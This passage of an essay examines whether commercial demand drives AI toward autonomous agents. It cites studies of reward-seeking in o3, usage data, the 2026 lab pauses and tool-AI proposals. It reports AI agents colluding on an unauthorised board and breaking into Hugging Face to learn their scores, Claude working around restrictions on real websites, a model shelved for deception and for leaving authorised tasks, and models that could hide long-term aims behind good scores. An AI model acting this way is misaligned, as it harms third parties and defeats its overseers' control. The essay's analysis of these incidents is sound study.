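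Ngo objected that nobody knew what the claim meant. He had already written in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah's criticism was broadly correct. In a comment on Grace's post, he compared expected utility to health points in a computer game. Characters die when their points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why having more points is better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof showing doctors how to set priorities with something like health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help them decide whom to treat first, but thought it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. Similarly, a utility function might describe an AI's choices quite well but be of little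 help to a developer trying to understand how the network produces them or predict whether they will change in a new situation.

The argument resumed under Shah's original post in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Shah had missed how the coherence argument works in practice. He argued that training that grades a system on later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, so a system with bizarre preferences over histories, like the twitching robot's, would not survive training. Another commenter divided this into two claims: that the AI's goals concern outcomes, and that a highly competent AI with such goals will seek power. Shah had argued that the first claim needs its own support. The commenter thought that developers now provide that support by rewarding models for results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

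This is a better argument than the one Shah attacked in 2018, and it fits Ngo's, since developers train on results in order to sell systems that get results. It is also a claim about what developers do, as Shah had said it would have to be. But a grader checks outcomes only up to the end of the task, so a model that learns to pursue those outcomes has not yet learned any goal for what happens afterward.

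The same commenter also imagined schoolchildren in a pretend stock market who care only about making prices show funny numbers. They would leave easy profits everywhere, so coherence arguments would fail to predict their behaviour. One reply was that these children would soon run out of money, leaving the coherent traders to set the prices. That is true of traders, but AI models currently stay in use mainly because developers keep them and customers pay for them, not because they make trading profits. The market therefore favours whatever behaviour developers and customers reward, whether or not it serves any goal of the model's.

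### What training on results has produced

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides some evidence about how reinforcement learning affects a model's motives. A model that wants to please its grader usually behaves like one that wants to help its user, because a good grader rewards helpful work. To tell these motives apart, the researchers made them conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which side it took. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

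The comparison follows one model through successive stages of training, which suggests that the training itself increased the tendency and that the model didn't simply pick it up from human text. The absence of safety training makes the effect easier to see, but it also makes the result less informative about the models companies sell, which go through further training.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical account of why traits spread during such training. Their framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. To see why this could happen, suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same environment, a trick that works only there has 1,000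 chances to earn reward. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has ten chances, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 1,000 rounds.

Customers want a single agent that can do many jobs, and developers have to train on many kinds of task to provide one. So if the prediction holds, demand for breadth could encourage reward-seeking even without any demand for autonomy. But doing what the user asked also works across environments. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, for example by passing a program that cheats on its tests. Whether training favors reward-seeking therefore depends largely on how often graders make such mistakes and whether developers find them before the model does.

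In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed how far agents might go for a score. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators would score them, more than stealing the answers.

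Yudkowsky cited the break-in as evidence for his side, since agents with truly incoherent preferences could hardly have managed it. The break-in does show agents pursuing an aim persistently and together, well outside the limits of their task. It also shows that agents can take drastic measures for a small aim. These agents attacked another company to get information about a test, which is dangerous whatever they wanted afterwards.

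Wanting a good score is still different from having a lasting, large-scale goal. Suppose an agent can either get a higher score today or obtain computing power usable only after the test. An agent that seeks reward within its task would take the score, while one with plans for the following year might take the computing power and would have a reason to hide this. METR's finding about motive fits an agent that seeks reward within its task better.

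Shah gave a reason in 2019 to expect this. Training would select against a system that spent an episode earning money for later, because the system would neglect its task and get no reward. A commenter doubted this, because a model that learns that X brings reward might want X itself and never learn that X stops counting when the episode ends. Shah's reasoning also covers only goals that reduce the system's reward during training. A model with a long-term aim could work hard for a high score because it expected that to help it later, and its scores would look the same as an honest model's.

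In an interview recorded in December 2025 and released by 80,000 Hours in mid-2026, Shah told Wiblin that he still found no compelling argument that AI would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he thought the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. Developers were running reinforcement learning on tasks of a week at most, he said, so the natural prediction was that models would learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. The findings about o3, published seven months after the recording, fit that prediction. Shah also said that aligned models will pursue instrumental subgoals, because most such subgoals are "a good idea regardless of your goal". An agent that asks for more computing power may need it for the job, so the request alone is weak evidence of its other goals.

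Shah's reassurance about goals depends on how long the training tasks last. Customers who will pay for an afternoon's work from an agent will presumably pay more for a month's, which gives developers a reason to train on longer tasks. As the tasks get longer, a model that plans only for the reward at the end of its task will plan further ahead.

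## What have developers and buyers chosen since AI agents went on sale?

Developers were promoting autonomous agents before customers had much chance to buy them. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft and Google promoted agents at their 2025 developer conferences. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects such announcements. It explains them much as Ngo would, saying that agents make business sense, users want them and investors are excited. Announcements mostly show what sellers hope for. The laboratories have since published data on how people use the agents. These data are better evidence about buyers, although the laboratories also sell the agents.

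### How long agents run, and who approves

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers timed each Claude Code turn, which ran until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed for months. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic inferred that users' trust and more ambitious projects had contributed to it, and that the models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. Running time is a crude measure of autonomy, though, since a faster model can do the same job unsupervised in less time.

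At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in. That works well for file edits, which can be undone, but less well for an email to a customer.

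Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions that Claude took through its API, the interface that lets companies build Claude into their own software. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

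In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which lets Claude work for longer without stopping for approval, the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that approval can become a habit. Gwern had predicted this kind of decline in human checking. But careful users would also approve most prompts if nearly all the commands were harmless. To tell the difference, someone would have to slip in dangerous commands and count how many users refused them. Anthropic says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. The new default also makes later usage figures harder to interpret, because many people keep a product's default settings.

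*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to study Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, and finds that people are giving it bigger jobs. In a small sample of individual users, the share who made at least one request estimated to take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A model estimated those hours from the wording of the requests, so the figures don't show how often Codex completed the work.

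People still mostly decide what AI agents should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about carrying out the work. This is close to the kind of useful AI Ngo described, which works out how to reach a goal that a person assigns. The study excludes sessions that run without a person in the conversation, which make up a substantial share of use and are probably the most autonomous.

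### The market for advice

Coding agents attract unusual customers, so the largest study of ChatGPT is a useful check. It drew on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users asked for advice or information in 49% of messages, asked the model to perform a task in 40% and expressed themselves in 11%. Among messages about work, 56% were requests to perform a task. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes requests for advice or information as a growing category that users rate highly. The 40% of messages that requested a task also include a lot of tool AI by Karnofsky's test, since someone who asks for a draft letter still has to read and send it.

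The study ended soon after Codex first appeared, so it can't show whether people would have preferred an agent. Johnston and colleagues' figures for the 28 days to June 11, 2026 are more informative. In the table, tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and the last column covers one week.

| Users | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | Codex users who never ran two agents at once |
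|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% | 63.9% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% | 10.7% |

Far more people still use AI for advice and conversation than use agents, though agents already produce more tokens within organisations. Ngo's argument depends on how much customers will pay, which neither measure quite captures. Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe and a company that runs agents all day, and counting tokens favours agents because they produce so much text on the way to a result.

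OpenAI doesn't limit its staff's use of agents and has run training sessions to encourage it, so its experience shows what happens when agents are nearly free to the user and the employer is keen. In the company's later-adopting departments, such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from roughly 20% to 75% within about a month in spring 2026. Among legal staff at outside organisations, the average user's share was 1.9%. The gap suggests that much of the slow adoption elsewhere comes from habits, permissions and access to files, which a determined employer can change.

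Anthropic's figures do not show a steady rise in delegation either. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API as automation, meaning that people handed over a task with little further input, compared with about half of conversations on its chat site. Two months later, automation on the chat site had fallen to 45%, and collaborative use was at 52%. By February 2026 the collaborative share was 53%, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) reports that automation had fallen sharply in the API data too, and that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks.

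Some of this happened because coding was moving from the chat site to Claude Code, which left the chat site with more conversational requests. PPC Land also attributes the fall in the API data to a change in how workflows are classified. How much people direct Claude depends heavily on the product. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in Claude's chat and office products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users gave Claude more autonomy even when the comparison was limited to one model, Sonnet.

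The same model serves people who want to talk through a blog post and people who want the model to write it for them. People who want advice therefore help pay for models that developers also train to be agents, so demand for advice doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to build less agentic models.

### What the extra autonomy produces

Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, but the people who chose it may already have been busier programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, though developers under such an order can raise the count by splitting one change into two. The share of pull requests that the firm later reversed did not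 rise, which is fairly good news about quality, but reversals catch only the faults that somebody notices.

AI's effect on software development shrinks at the stages closer to the customer. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

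Amdahl's law, which Gwern uses to argue for removing people, could explain such a gap. Suppose coding makes up a fraction p of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30% if 1 / ((1 − p) + p/2.8) = 1.3, which makes p about 0.36. At that share, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%. This is a rough estimate, because 180% is the top of a range and coding activity can increase without coding getting faster.

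Human review is part of the remaining work, and the title of He and colleagues' paper suggests that it is the constraint. Johnston and colleagues, citing research by Demirer and colleagues, also describe human work later in the process as an important bottleneck. But that work also includes deciding which features are worth building and persuading customers to install them. The weak growth in downloads suggests that few people were eager to use some of the extra software, and letting agents approve their own code would not find users for it. Review is probably a bottleneck inside many firms but not the main limit on what the software earns.

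### Autonomy under rules in Utah

Where a mistake can injure someone, regulators may decide how quickly human supervision is reduced. Utah began a pilot on October 5, 2026 that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

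For the first 100 patients, this is tool AI, because a doctor makes each decision. After that it is agent AI, even if the software hasn't changed. The safety case depends on what can be learned from those first patients. If the true rate of serious errors were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases would be about 5% (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A clean record over 500 patients would lower the corresponding error rate to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be a poor standard for chemotherapy, so a regulator who wanted to extend the scheme would need far more cases or a much slower handover.

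The pilot is too new to show how patients fare. It does show that caution can determine how quickly AI gains autonomy without preventing it. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines.

### The commercial case for caution

Ben Garfinkel objected that Ngo had underestimated this sort of caution. In *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of responses to Ngo's work, he pointed out that governments and firms are often slow and wary with risky technology, such as self-driving cars and military drones. The later history of self-driving cars supports him. General Motors' Cruise lost its permits to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the next year.

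A coding agent is easier to adopt than a driverless car because its mistakes can usually be undone, the buyer needs no permit, and it can't injure anyone in a crash. The examples therefore give more reason to expect caution in medicine, transport and war than in offices, where agents are spreading fastest and where developers learn to make them more capable.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Organisations will want to see a system handle less important decisions reliably before they let it make important ones, and a system that takes instructions absurdly literally will fail at those early tasks. They add that firms can control a system by auditing it, limiting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down, as well as by approving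 each step. They expect supervising AI to become a larger part of people's jobs.

If this is right, misalignment will cost firms money early, and Ngo is wrong to assume that alignment problems stay minor until late. The argument is strongest for failures that the buyer can see and has to pay for. It is weaker when the failure harms someone else, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or when a system behaves well on small jobs because it expects to be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of deception as an engineering problem. They may be right, but a good record on small jobs won't show whether engineers have solved it.

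### The pauses of 2026

By the second half of 2026, alignment failures had begun to delay the leading developers' work. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

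OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, since customers would mind those faults. But OpenAI kept its plan to sell agents, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

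Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters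 against misuse improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

None of these steps turned an agent into a tool. The internet restrictions apply only during training and testing inside the laboratories, and customers can still buy systems that act for them. Anthropic had made auto mode the default in August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Developers responded to misbehaving agents by strengthening safeguards and taking more time, roughly what one would expect from firms that think autonomy is worth keeping.

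How much this weakens Ngo's condition depends on how close AGI was in 2026. If it was close, the serious problems appeared about when he assumed they would, after developers had committed themselves to agents. If it was still some way off, the problems appeared early and could still have more influence on what developers build. A few months of pauses are too little evidence to tell which is true, but they do show that misalignment can stop a launch without changing what kind of system the company wants to launch.

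### Tools by design

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty, so that the system would give a probability where the evidence was thin instead of settling confidently on one theory. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and choose experiments.

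Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and a separate rule would block any action whose probability exceeds a threshold. This may be the Scientist AI's best chance of finding customers, because a firm could buy the guardrail without giving up its agents. But the guardrail would have to be very accurate. If a job takes 100 harmless actions and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 63% of jobs will have at least one false alarm. If the chance is one in 10,000, about 1% of jobs will. Users now approve 97% of prompts, and they would soon switch off a guardrail that interrupted most jobs.

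The 2025 paper offers a design and a research plan, so it can't show that a Scientist AI would match an agent of similar cost. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of commercial products by Yang and colleagues (2026), described by Johnston and colleagues, which matched tasks across Perplexity's Search and its more autonomous Computer. Computer did substantially more of the work, shortened completion times and widened the range of tasks people attempted. Tools do compete well with agents where the answer itself is the valuable part. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, became a standard resource in biology even though it doesn't carry out experiments.

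In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Rather than rely on tools winning in an open market, he would have governments stop developers from combining all three at or above top human levels. His "Tool AI" is therefore broader than Karnofsky's and can include a narrow system that acts quite independently, as long as people can control it at a level that matches its capability.

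To keep developers on that side of the line, Aguirre proposes hard legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, with enforcement partly built into the chips. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, but he believes the political will is missing.

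Liability for the damage agents cause would make them less attractive to firms. Suppose an agent earns a firm $2 million more than a tool would, but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so a firm that had to pay for all of it should choose the tool. A firm with only $1 billion to lose would expect to pay only $1 million, so it should still choose the agent unless the law also requires it to carry enough insurance. No firm or insurer could pay for the catastrophes that worry Aguirre most, so his proposal also needs the caps.
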